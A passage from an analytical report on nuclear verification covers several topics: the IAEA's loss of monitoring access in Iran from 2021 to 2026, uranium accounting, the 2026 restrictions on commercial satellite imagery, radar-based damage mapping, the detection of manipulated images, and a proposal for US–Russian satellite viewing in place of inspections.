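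Developers who want to work on verification itself have a better route through their governments. According to the IAEA, 23 states and the European Commission supported safeguards through 281 research and support tasks in the year to June 2025, supplying equipment, expertise and access to facilities for testing. An Australian programme, for example, produced computer-vision software for a robot that checks used fuel underwater. The agency also gives some outside contributors simulated accounting data instead of real records.

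Paragraph 5 binds only the agency, so it does not stop a government or plant operator from filming its own storage pond and giving the footage to developers. Several operators could combine their footage into a public training set covering different layouts, lighting and equipment. They would need to remove commercial secrets and details useful to thieves. The states most willing to take part would probably be those that inspectors worry about least. This selection bias may not matter much for detecting movements, because a fuel container looks similar whoever owns it.

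Public training data would let outsiders compare their methods, but the IAEA might prefer to keep its final model secret, because anyone with a copy could try different ways of moving a container until they found one the model missed. The IAEA could let outside teams submit programs, test them on its own computers, and report only the scores. Developers would then learn how well their programs worked without seeing the footage, but agency staff would have to prepare the tests and check that the scores didn't reveal confidential information.

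## Iran's withdrawal of cameras and inspections

IAEA staff can analyse what the agency's cameras and inspectors record, but a state can stop them from recording. Iran has done this in stages since 2021. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency has been unable to check 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. By an IAEA yardstick, this is enough for 10 nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

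### The loss of access from 2021 to 2026

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. It also accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran's parliament later passed a law to end the extra monitoring.

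On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" eight days later. The measures listed in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) include the Additional Protocol, which had let inspectors visit places beyond the declared facilities, and modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Code 3.1 was a legal obligation that Iran could not drop unilaterally.

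A compromise kept the extra cameras running. Iran stored the recordings under seal, and the agency would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. According to the United States Institute of Peace, hardline lawmakers wanted Iran's atomic energy organization to delete the footage when the first three-month term ran out in May 2021, but the two sides renewed the arrangement. The following month, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. Inspectors did not install replacements until December, and could not rule out that the workshop had made something in the meantime.

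In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all 27 cameras installed under the deal, along with other monitoring devices. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran was responding to a resolution it called "hasty and unbalanced" and blamed on false information from Israel. Grossi said in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment returned within three to four weeks. The gap lasted much longer, and in May 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and would not be able to restore it.

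Inspectors kept checking declared nuclear material under the ordinary safeguards agreement until 13 June 2025, when Israel began attacking Iran. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Some inspections resumed that August. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. It had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

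The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its work there. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but by November it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

The agency sent its latest report to member states on 13 November 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the report singles out an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks. Inspectors have never seen the plant or its design plans. They do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran had still been applying Code 3.1, it would have had to report the plant when it made the decision to build.

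### How continuity of knowledge works

Continuity of knowledge lets inspectors rely on an old measurement without repeating it. For a store of enriched uranium, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors read the tag on each cylinder, weigh the cylinder and measure how enriched the uranium is.
2. They attach seals that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and aim cameras at the store.
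3. On the next visit they check the seals and review the pictures. If the seals are intact and the pictures show no movement, the earlier measurements still stand.
4. If a seal is broken or the pictures have a gap, inspectors measure the cylinders again.

Seals, cameras and measurements make up for each other's weaknesses. A broken seal is evidence that somebody opened a container, but not of what they did with it. A camera records movement but not what is inside a cylinder. A measurement is certain to hold only for the day inspectors took it.

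A gap in monitoring does less harm if the material is still there to measure. When inspectors find all the cylinders in the store, they can re-establish the stock by measuring each one. They cannot do the same for centrifuges that Iran made during the gap. They could count the ones Iran showed them, but without a complete list they could not tell whether it had hidden others.

Later footage cannot fill the gap either. Suppose a camera records 16 cylinders in a room, fails for a month, and then records 16 again. The operator may have left them alone, emptied some, or replaced some with copies, and the later footage would look the same in each case. An AI model could produce a likely account of the missing month from the plant's usual routine, but that account would assume that the operator had behaved normally, which is what inspectors need to check.

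Evidence about the early part of the centrifuge gap may still exist, because the agency and Iran stored the recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 under seal. If all 27 cameras had taken a picture every ten minutes throughout that period, there would be about 1.8 million pictures, which AI could sort quickly. If the recordings survived the bombing, Iran is withholding data that a model could use. The recordings would not cover the missing months at Karaj or anything after June 2022.

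### Accounting for the uranium

Inspectors could use the IAEA's accounting equation to calculate how much of Iran's 60% uranium is unaccounted for. They would add receipts, including newly enriched uranium, to the opening stock, then subtract shipments, including losses, and the closing stock.

The opening stock is fairly certain. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The figure for the other 8 kilograms is based on information from Iran and estimates from the past operation of its plants. The agency has been unable to establish any of the other three terms since then.

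The table uses invented figures, in kilograms, to show what could happen. For comparison, the agency treats about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% as roughly enough for one bomb.

| Case | Opening stock | Receipts | Shipments and losses | Closing stock | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find everything | 440.9 | 0 | 0 | 440.9 | 0 |
| Inspectors find only part of it | 440.9 | 0 | 0 | 390.9 | 50 |
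| Nobody measures the closing stock | 440.9 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | Anything from 0 to 440.9 |
| Iran reports that bombing destroyed 60 kg | 440.9 | 0 | 60, unconfirmed | 380.9 | 0 if the report is true, up to 60 if it is false |
| Iran secretly enriches 50 kg more and hides it | 440.9 | 50, but 0 in the accounts | 0 | 440.9 | 0 in the accounts, 50 in reality |

The current situation most resembles the case with no measured closing stock, except that the agency does not know the receipts or losses either. Even if the agency knew that no uranium had come in or gone out, it could not infer that the closing stock is still 440.9 kilograms without assuming that none is unaccounted for, which is what inspectors are trying to check. No amount of computing power can solve the equation without more measurements.

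Nuclear material lost in the strikes could be hard to account for even after inspectors return. Rauf (2025), a former head of the IAEA's office for verification and security policy, warns in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the strikes may have scattered material or turned it into airborne particles. If inspectors could estimate a 60-kilogram loss from the debris only to within 50%, their estimate could be off by as much as 30 kilograms, most of what a bomb needs.

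The removal of the cameras in 2022 also affects the uranium accounts. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It is therefore plausible that Iran has added no enriched uranium to its stockpile since then. But the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has made since February 2021, so it cannot rule out that a hidden plant has enriched more.

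Inspectors also have to measure enrichment, because weight alone could mislead them. The stock contains at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. If Iran enriched the whole stock to 90%, the product would weigh no more than 294 kilograms, so it would be more dangerous even though it weighed less than the current stock.

### What remote evidence can show

The agency has used commercial satellite images, when companies are willing to supply them, to follow events at sites it cannot enter. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused. The agency had also seen activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and reported that it could not confirm its purpose without going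 there.

Satellites are better at recording damage. In March 2026 the agency's analysts could see that new attacks had damaged the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that produced heavy water, which some reactors use.

| Subject | What remote evidence could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Damage, repairs and new construction | Whether equipment inside works |
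| Vehicles | How many came, when, and of what type | What a closed lorry carried |
| Tunnels | Entrances, access roads and excavated rock | The full layout and what is stored inside |
| Enriched uranium | Places where Iran might keep it | How much there is, how enriched it is, or which room it is in |

Highly enriched uranium is especially hard to track because it takes up little space. Rauf estimates that Iran's 60% stock would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. Sixteen such cylinders would total less than 0.2 cubic metres. Even with space between them to prevent a chain reaction, they would probably fit in one lorry. The uranium's radiation is also far too weak for a satellite to detect.

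A site can be visible for years without its purpose becoming clear. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025) describes a tunnel site near Natanz whose halls may lie 80 to 100 metres underground. Analysts had spotted a new security wall and roads there. These would be consistent with the centrifuge assembly plant Iran announced in 2020, but also with a secret enrichment plant or a uranium store. The IAEA has never inspected the site.

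Governments may know more from their own intelligence. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, and Western powers also think most of the stock is intact. Both beliefs may well be right, but nobody has confirmed them by measurement. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that when each country relies on its own intelligence, negotiators have no agreed facts to start from.

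### Iran's reasons and the agency's reply

Since the strikes, Iran has mainly cited security. In a letter of 2 February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and continuing threats. It has also argued that its safeguards agreement does not provide for war. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

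Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told its Board that the attacks had caused the present situation (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). The attacks reasonably explain why inspections ended in June 2025, but not why Iran removed the cameras three years earlier or why it has not answered the agency's older questions about undeclared nuclear material.

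Iran also fears leaks. In November it complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that nobody should disclose or misuse what the agency knows. The complaint has some basis, since Reuters and the Associated Press quoted the agency's confidential report on the day member states received it. But these reports contain far less detail than inspectors' records, and the Board often publishes them soon afterwards. It published the report of 4 June 2026 six days later.

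A leak of the cylinders' location would be much more serious, because an attacker could learn where to strike. The agency's confidentiality rules forbid its staff to disclose such information, but Iran would have to trust all of them to obey. The agency also reports to its Board, whose members include the United States, which bombed the sites. Still, secrecy that protects uranium from bombs would also hide a weapons programme, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose it serves.

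Grossi replied in February that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The agency holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi has also said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and offered to take Iran's security concerns into account when arranging visits. In November the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. The Associated Press account includes no specific reply to the complaint about confidentiality.

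The agency's legal case looks stronger, since Iran accepts that the agreement still applies and promises to resume full implementation when conditions permit. But the agency cannot inspect a tunnel if Iran refuses entry. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China and Russia, which can veto the Council's decisions, voted against the referral. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes them as unlikely to support new penalties.

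### How far AI could narrow the uncertainty

AI could get more out of the remaining evidence. A model could track vehicles across years of images of the Isfahan tunnels and pick out unusual traffic. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that Iran has moved the cylinders out, and the model finds a traffic pattern that is three times as likely if Iran moved them as if it did not. The chance then rises to 56%. If a better model found a pattern that was ten times as likely instead of three, the chance would rise to 81%, which might be enough to change where inspectors asked to go first.

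But if workers loaded the lorries inside the tunnel, a lorry carrying uranium would look the same from above as one carrying rubble. The traffic would then be equally likely in both cases, and even a perfect model would leave the estimate at 30%. The estimates would also not show how many cylinders Iran had moved. An inspector who could weigh and measure the cylinders would learn more about the stock in one visit than analysts could from years of satellite images.

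Better AI might even make Iran less willing to cooperate. Daley argues that states share less when others can learn more from their data, and this applies strongly to a state that expects to be bombed. A capable model might combine a few details from an Iranian declaration with satellite images to locate a storage site that Iran had not meant to reveal.

AI would be more useful if inspectors returned. According to Rauf, the agency has an accurate count of Iran's tagged cylinders from shortly before the strikes, sorted by quantity and enrichment. Software could compare these records with the tags that inspectors found and with Iran's new declarations, and flag discrepancies. It could also help plan the search, because inspectors might face unexploded bombs, toxic chemicals and contaminated rubble. If they found every cylinder intact, they could probably account for the 60% stock quite quickly.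 Establishing that Iran had not enriched more uranium elsewhere would take much longer, especially without a complete record of its centrifuges.

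## Commercial satellite imagery and the restrictions of 2026

While Iran keeps inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites, satellites are the main source of independent evidence about them. In March 2026, about a week after the latest war began, American companies started withholding their images of the region. Most of the withheld images exist, unlike the footage that the IAEA's cameras would have recorded if Iran had not removed them. The obstacle was therefore an access rule, which the companies could lift at any time.

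### What analysts need from an image

Resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. The sharpest commercial images have pixels 30 centimetres across. At that resolution, analysts can distinguish types and colours of vehicle but not usually individual people, according to *5 misconceptions about commercial satellite imagery* (2023) by L3Harris, an American defence contractor. The European Union's Copernicus programme gives its images away, but the sharpest from its Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across. The table shows how much difference this makes for a lorry 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, parked at a tunnel entrance.

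| Image | Pixel width | Pixels covering the lorry | What an analyst could probably tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (free) | 10 m | 0.3 | At most, that a spot on the road has changed shade |
| Medium-resolution commercial | 3 m | 3 | Something about the size of a lorry is there |
| Sharpest commercial | 30 cm | 330 | What type of lorry it is, and its colour |

In the Sentinel-2 picture, light from the lorry and the road around it mixes in a single value, and no software can reliably separate the two. Free images work better for large objects. A new hall measuring 100 by 60 metres would cover 60 Sentinel-2 pixels, so an analyst could follow its construction. Copernicus also has Sentinel-1 radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. They are useful for detecting ships and changes to buildings, as Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* explains.

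A satellite also has to pass at the right time. Suppose an excavator works at a tunnel entrance for three days. A company that photographs the site daily has three chances to catch it. A satellite that returns every five days, roughly the rate for Sentinel-2, has only a 60% chance of passing while the excavator is there, and cloud may still block the view. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day. No other commercial supplier does so as often, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

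Analysts need an older picture of the same place to recognize a change, so a deep archive is valuable even when new pictures are unavailable. They may also need new pictures quickly. For most of 2023, Sentinel-1 images went online, on average, less than three hours after the satellite took them.

Buyers of commercial images also need a suitable licence. A contract might let an analyst look at an image but not publish it, pass it to another organization or use it to train a model. Cost matters more for training a model than for looking at a single site. The European company Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for one high-resolution image. At $300 each, 5,000 training images would cost $1.5 million, excluding the cost of labelling them.

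### How the restrictions developed

In the first days of the war, news organizations used commercial images to report damage at US bases and to investigate a missile strike that killed about 175 people at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. On 6 March Planet put a four-day hold on new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. It then announced that the hold would last 14 days and also cover all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* dates this announcement to 9 March, and CJR to 11 March.

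On 4 April Planet made the hold indefinite and extended it to images taken from 8 March, local time. Many outlets dated the last available images to 9 March. If the 14-day hold had worked as announced, customers could already see images taken up to about 21 March, so the new rule apparently blocked access to nearly two weeks of images that Planet had already released. The company said it would still provide images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

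Under its own policy, Vantor, a US company formerly part of Maxar, may limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where US and allied forces are operating or that adversaries are attacking during a conflict. In March, it told The Spokesman-Review for *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that it would not delay the images of Iran it gives to journalists, although it had never given them images of US or allied forces. By April, it was slowing the release of Persian Gulf images to the media.

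Vantor's rule could leave longer-lasting gaps in the image record than Planet's. Planet's satellites photograph most land anyway, so it can release the pictures later. High-resolution satellites such as Vantor's often photograph a place because a customer has ordered it. If Vantor refuses the order and nobody else places one, it may never take the picture.

Planet had restored its Middle East imagery by 5 July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Two days later the United States resumed its attacks on Iran. On 13 July the EU's member states agreed to a US request to delay the release of the EU's free Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of one area by 24 hours. The corners listed in the annex to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of open sea off Oman, with no Iranian nuclear site inside.

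Two weeks after publishing this decision, the EU declared it null and void. Users had also noticed delays that no published decision covered. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found gaps in April that appeared to last 24 to 48 hours. In late October the investigative group Bellingcat reported that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been arriving more than 24 hours late since March. Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission then admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied.

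In the United States, access seems to have improved unevenly. Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite images, told customers on 6 October that the no-go zones for high-resolution images had shrunk significantly in recent weeks (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). Yet a month later *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times opinion video, described a blackout lasting much of the year. Abdel-Ghani (2026) summarizes the video in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* and says that the restrictions had spread to Gaza and Lebanon. *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), published by Euronews on 30 November, also lists Gaza and southern Lebanon.

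These late reports are not proof that companies imposed a new blackout in November. Some may describe restrictions from earlier in the year, and the media were certainly getting some recent pictures. Abdel-Ghani's article itself includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

### Requests and legal orders

Since 1992, every US operator of a commercial imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence includes "shutter control", which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons. CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power. Changes in 2020 narrowed it, and officials promised that any restriction would cover the smallest area and shortest time necessary.

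A different rule applies to Israel. The Kyl–Bingaman amendment of 1996 lets US regulators license pictures of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. In 2020 the regulators changed the limit from 2 metres to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were selling sharper images. The limit on detail applies in peace as well as war, but it does not cover Iran, so it cannot explain the restrictions there.

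The government can also restrict access to images by buying exclusive rights to them. On 7 October 2001, the day US air strikes on Afghanistan began, a US mapping agency signed a contract for exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with one-metre resolution. The initial price was more than $1.9 million, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website. The contract had much the same effect as an order. This would be harder to repeat now, because the government would have to make similar deals with companies in many countries.

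In 2026 the US government mostly relied on requests.

| Restriction | Who asked for it | Was it a legal order? |
|---|---|---|
| Planet's delays in March | Planet called them its own decision. Three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged companies to limit access. | No |
| Planet's indefinite hold in April | The US government, according to Planet's email to customers | No. The email described the hold as voluntary. |
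| Vantor's controls | Vantor said it decided alone and had no explicit request from the government. | No known order |
| The EU delay off Oman in July | The United States, through a diplomatic request on 26 May | Yes. It bound the European Commission until the EU declared it void. |
| Other delays to EU images | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Planet said in its email that the US government had asked "all satellite imagery providers" to withhold images, which is hard to reconcile with Vantor's account. Perhaps officials approached Vantor less formally, or saw no need to ask because its policy already did what they wanted.

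These companies can in principle refuse a request, but they have good reason to agree. The US government is their biggest customer, as Ballinger points out in the video. Defence and intelligence work brings in as much as 59% of revenue in some cases, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation. The summary adds that US intelligence officials had confirmed giving companies guidance on sensitive areas, and that blank patches had appeared over places as far from Iran as Crete, South Sudan and an air base in California.

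Informal restrictions are harder to check than formal ones. The void EU decision at least gave the area's coordinates, a reason and the name of the requesting government, although it had no end date. American customers got a notice from a company, and the government did not have to show anyone that the restricted area was as small as possible. A formal order under shutter control would have set a clearer standard for judging the government's conduct.

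The rules may soon become stricter. In early December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. The plan could bring the informal requests under written rules, but its supporters want more control over what the companies sell.

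### Protecting soldiers and the problem of foreign suppliers

The security argument is strongest for targets that move. Aircraft photographed this morning may still be parked in the same place tonight, but probably won't be in two weeks. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center in the United States, accepted the case for a delay but told CJR that two weeks would be enough to solve the targeting problem. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing pictures. The US agencies that CJR approached either declined to comment or did not reply.

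Lair may slightly overrate the two-week delay, which does little to protect fixed buildings because a hangar has the same coordinates in an old picture as in a new one. However, an indefinite hold would not protect most hangars either, because Iran could have found them in pictures from before the war. The hold would mainly prevent Iran from using new pictures to check what its missiles had hit and decide whether to fire again.

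Evidence from Ukraine partly supports the concern about targeting. The Ukrainian research group Molfar examined 321 cases and found that in 277 of them somebody had ordered images of the exact location a few days before a Russian strike, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Satellite cos. sell images of Ukrainian locations later targeted by Russian missiles*. This is suspicious, but it does not prove that Russia placed the orders, because journalists and Ukraine's allies also want pictures of places under threat. A better test would compare these orders with orders for similar places that Russia did not attack.

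CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, but they had other sources. In January the Chinese company MizarVision supplied a newspaper with detailed pictures of the US military build-up at bases in the Middle East. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite images to Iran, and in September *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (SatNews, 2026) reported that Russia had helped too. General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, told a conference in April that it is increasingly impossible to hide operations in wartime.

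Foreign suppliers weaken the argument for restrictions but do not completely defeat it, because a Chinese or Russian image might arrive later than an American one or leave Iran owing a political favour. But if Iran could get most of what it needed elsewhere, the restrictions probably harmed it less than they harmed journalists and researchers, who had less money and could not ask Russia for help.

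Some of them found substitutes. Airbus continued to supply pictures of damage in Iran, though it would not say whether it had delayed them or made them less sharp. Resellers in Germany, Australia and South Korea also offered pictures. An organization that verifies treaties could use the same suppliers, and the number of suppliers is growing. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes a Turkish military satellite with a resolution of 0.7 metres. At that resolution, the lorry in the example above would cover about 60 pixels. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres.

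Kelevitch warns that buyers who change suppliers may just become dependent on another one. The Emirati satellites came from a partnership with the Finnish company Iceye, and Finland belongs to the EU, which agreed to the US request in July. In treaty verification, both sides also need to trust the evidence. Iran would have reason to question images from the Emirates, which helped Iran's enemies in the war, and Western governments might question Chinese images of Iran.

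### Effects on the monitoring of nuclear sites

Abdel-Ghani says the restrictions have harmed the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme, among other activities. Nobody has measured this harm, but it probably depends on what analysts are looking for. A new enrichment hall takes months to build, so analysts would still see it after a 14-day delay, and could follow its outline in free Sentinel-2 images. Counting lorries at the Isfahan tunnels requires frequent, sharp images, which Planet and Vantor restricted.

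A long hold is therefore much worse for verification than a short one. Suppose Iran had moved its enriched uranium out of the tunnels on 20 March. Under the 14-day rule, Planet's customers could have seen the lorries by 3 April. Under the indefinite hold, they might have waited about 15 weeks, until early July, and the lorries' destination would have been much harder to trace by then. Only the shorter delay would fit within the IAEA's monthly interval between checks on such material.

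It is unclear whether the IAEA lost access to any images. Published accounts of the restrictions identify journalists, researchers and humanitarian groups as the users who lost access, and do not mention the agency. Its analysts could see new damage at Natanz in March 2026, so they had at least some recent images. These could have come from a foreign supplier, a friendly government, or an American company that made an exception. Planet's offer to release images for "urgent, mission-critical requirements" might well cover nuclear inspectors. But any such exception would be at Planet's discretion, and the agency cannot force a company to sell.

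Outside analysts also contribute to nuclear monitoring. For example, they found China's new missile silos. Their work lets the public test what governments say. In early March, Vantor wrote that its images had captured reconstruction at several Iranian nuclear and missile sites. After the restrictions, outsiders had fewer ways to check such a statement or to notice something Vantor had not mentioned.

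Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, explained in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that older satellite images can still help investigators work out where someone filmed a video. Without recent images, though, Bellingcat has to qualify its findings more carefully. Vantor's policy could also interfere with locating videos, because it can restrict the sale of old images as well as new ones.

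Gaps in the images can mislead automated monitoring. A program that counted vehicles at a tunnel from Planet's daily pictures would have had no pictures to use for almost four months. It would need to record those days as "unknown", because a zero would look like evidence that no vehicles came. Filling the gap with an average from quieter months would probably give too low a count, because companies withhold pictures of the places and weeks with the most activity.

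### Mapping damage with radar

Automated mapping of war damage shows to what extent better software can make up for worse images. On 7 April, three days after Planet's hold became indefinite, Bellingcat released a free tool that uses Sentinel-1 radar to find possible damage in Iran and the Gulf. MiGFlug, a company that blogs about military aviation, says Bellingcat released the tool because of the imagery blackout.

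The tool looks at each pixel separately. An intact building reflects radar in much the same way every time the satellite passes, and a heap of rubble reflects it differently. *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark*, Bellingcat's article about the tool, explains that it compares the year before a war with one month after the war began. The statistical method is a t-test, which in a standard form calculates

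*t* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*s*² / *n* + *u*² / *m*).

Here *b* is the pixel's average brightness before the war and *a* is its average afterwards. The usual spread of the readings is *s* before and *u* after, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of images before and after. The further *t* is from zero, the less likely the difference arose by chance.

Suppose a pixel has 30 images from before the war and 3 from after it, and its brightness normally varies by about 1 unit. If the average brightness changed by 2 units, *t* would be 3.3, and the tool would probably flag the pixel. If it changed by only 0.5 units, *t* would be 0.8, which could easily be chance. A field or car park whose brightness always varies a lot would need a bigger change to be flagged.

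A 24-hour delay would hardly affect this method, because the map covers a month and would be only a day out of date. Losing images would do more harm. With two images from after the war instead of three, *t* in the first example would fall from 3.3 to 2.7. The EU delays therefore mattered much more for tracking ships than for mapping ruined buildings.

The method has limits that a better algorithm would not remove. Demolishing an old warehouse can change its radar reflection in much the same way as bombing it. If undamaged pixels cross the damage threshold by chance one time in a thousand, a city of a million pixels would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Bellingcat recommends checking the places the tool highlights, for instance in Sentinel-2 images. These images can confirm that something happened to a row of warehouses, but they may not show whether a small house lost its roof.

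That requires high-resolution images, as does finding out what kind of building it was and what weapon hit it. Abdel-Ghani describes a 2023 tool that monitored destruction in Gaza by combining European images with sharp American ones, and reports that the restrictions make both questions harder to answer. Machine learning is still valuable when sharp images are available, because there may be far too many for people to examine. GIJN reports that the Ukrainian newsroom Texty used it to find patterns of destruction across large areas.

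The restrictions also affect the labels used to test radar tools. To measure how often a tool is wrong, its developers need to know which buildings were actually damaged, and high-resolution images are often the only way to find out without visiting. Bellingcat applied the radar method to earlier wars in Gaza, Syria, Iraq and Ukraine. Its error rate could be different in Iran, where the buildings and weapons are different, and outsiders had few ways to measure it while high-resolution images were unavailable.

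### Manipulated images

Analysts who obtain a picture still have to decide whether it is genuine, and restrictions on access make that harder. In July Google paused its use of AI in satellite images after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture of fires on and around Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. Anyone could publish such a picture during a war and claim that a satellite had taken it.

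AI can also mislead analysts when nobody intends to deceive them. Some software sharpens a blurred picture by adding details that usually appear in similar scenes. The result may look like a commercial image with 1-metre pixels, but the extra detail comes from the model's training data. In the example of the lorry, the software might draw a convincing vehicle where the satellite recorded only a darker patch. For verification, analysts would need to keep the original image and base their findings on it.

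The best way to check a doubtful image is usually to compare it with one from an independent source. In May the Washington Post did this with 128 satellite images of damaged US bases that Iranian media had published. Its reporters compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images and also used older high-resolution images from Planet. They concluded that the Iranian images were genuine and counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US sites, far more than the government had acknowledged.

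Evan Hill, one of the reporters, would normally have used recent American images, which, according to CJR, would have given the team more precision and full confidence in the Iranian pictures. Sentinel-2 images can confirm that a large building burned down, but they can't show whether a picture has been faked by adding or removing something much smaller than a Sentinel-2 pixel, such as a single lorry. The smaller the disputed detail, the more investigators need the kind of image that the companies withheld.

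Genuine pictures can still mislead. In older Planet images, the Post's reporters found ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in the pictures Iran had released. Iran had chosen what to publish, and a government accused of breaking a treaty could do the same with pictures of its own sites. Inspectors would be safer ordering images directly from several suppliers and choosing the places and dates themselves. Companies could also sign their files digitally, as IMS stations do, but a signature doesn't show which pictures a company has withheld.

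## A proposal to replace nuclear inspections with agreed satellite viewing

Satellites could show much more of a country's nuclear forces if that country opened the doors and removed the covers that normally hide them. In November 2025, Morić and Korda, of Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that the United States and Russia do this for each other in place of on-site inspections. At agreed times, as the other's satellites passed overhead, each country would display missiles, bombers or re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect individual warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere).

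The CTBTO's recordings and Planet's pictures of Iran exist whether or not outsiders are allowed to use them. But nobody can photograph the re-entry vehicles on a missile until the inspected state uncovers them, so that state would have to help create the evidence.

### What New START provided and when it stopped

Besides its cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers. Each re-entry vehicle on a missile counted as one warhead. Each bomber also counted as one warhead, even though it could carry 16 to 20, because both sides normally keep bombers' weapons in storage, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

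| Measure | What each side received | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanges | Warhead totals twice a year, with numbers for each missile and submarine base | Early 2023, on both sides |
| Notifications | Reports of changes, such as a missile going into storage | Russia stopped on 28 February 2023 and the United States on 1 June |
| Inspections | Up to 18 short-notice visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons | 2020 |

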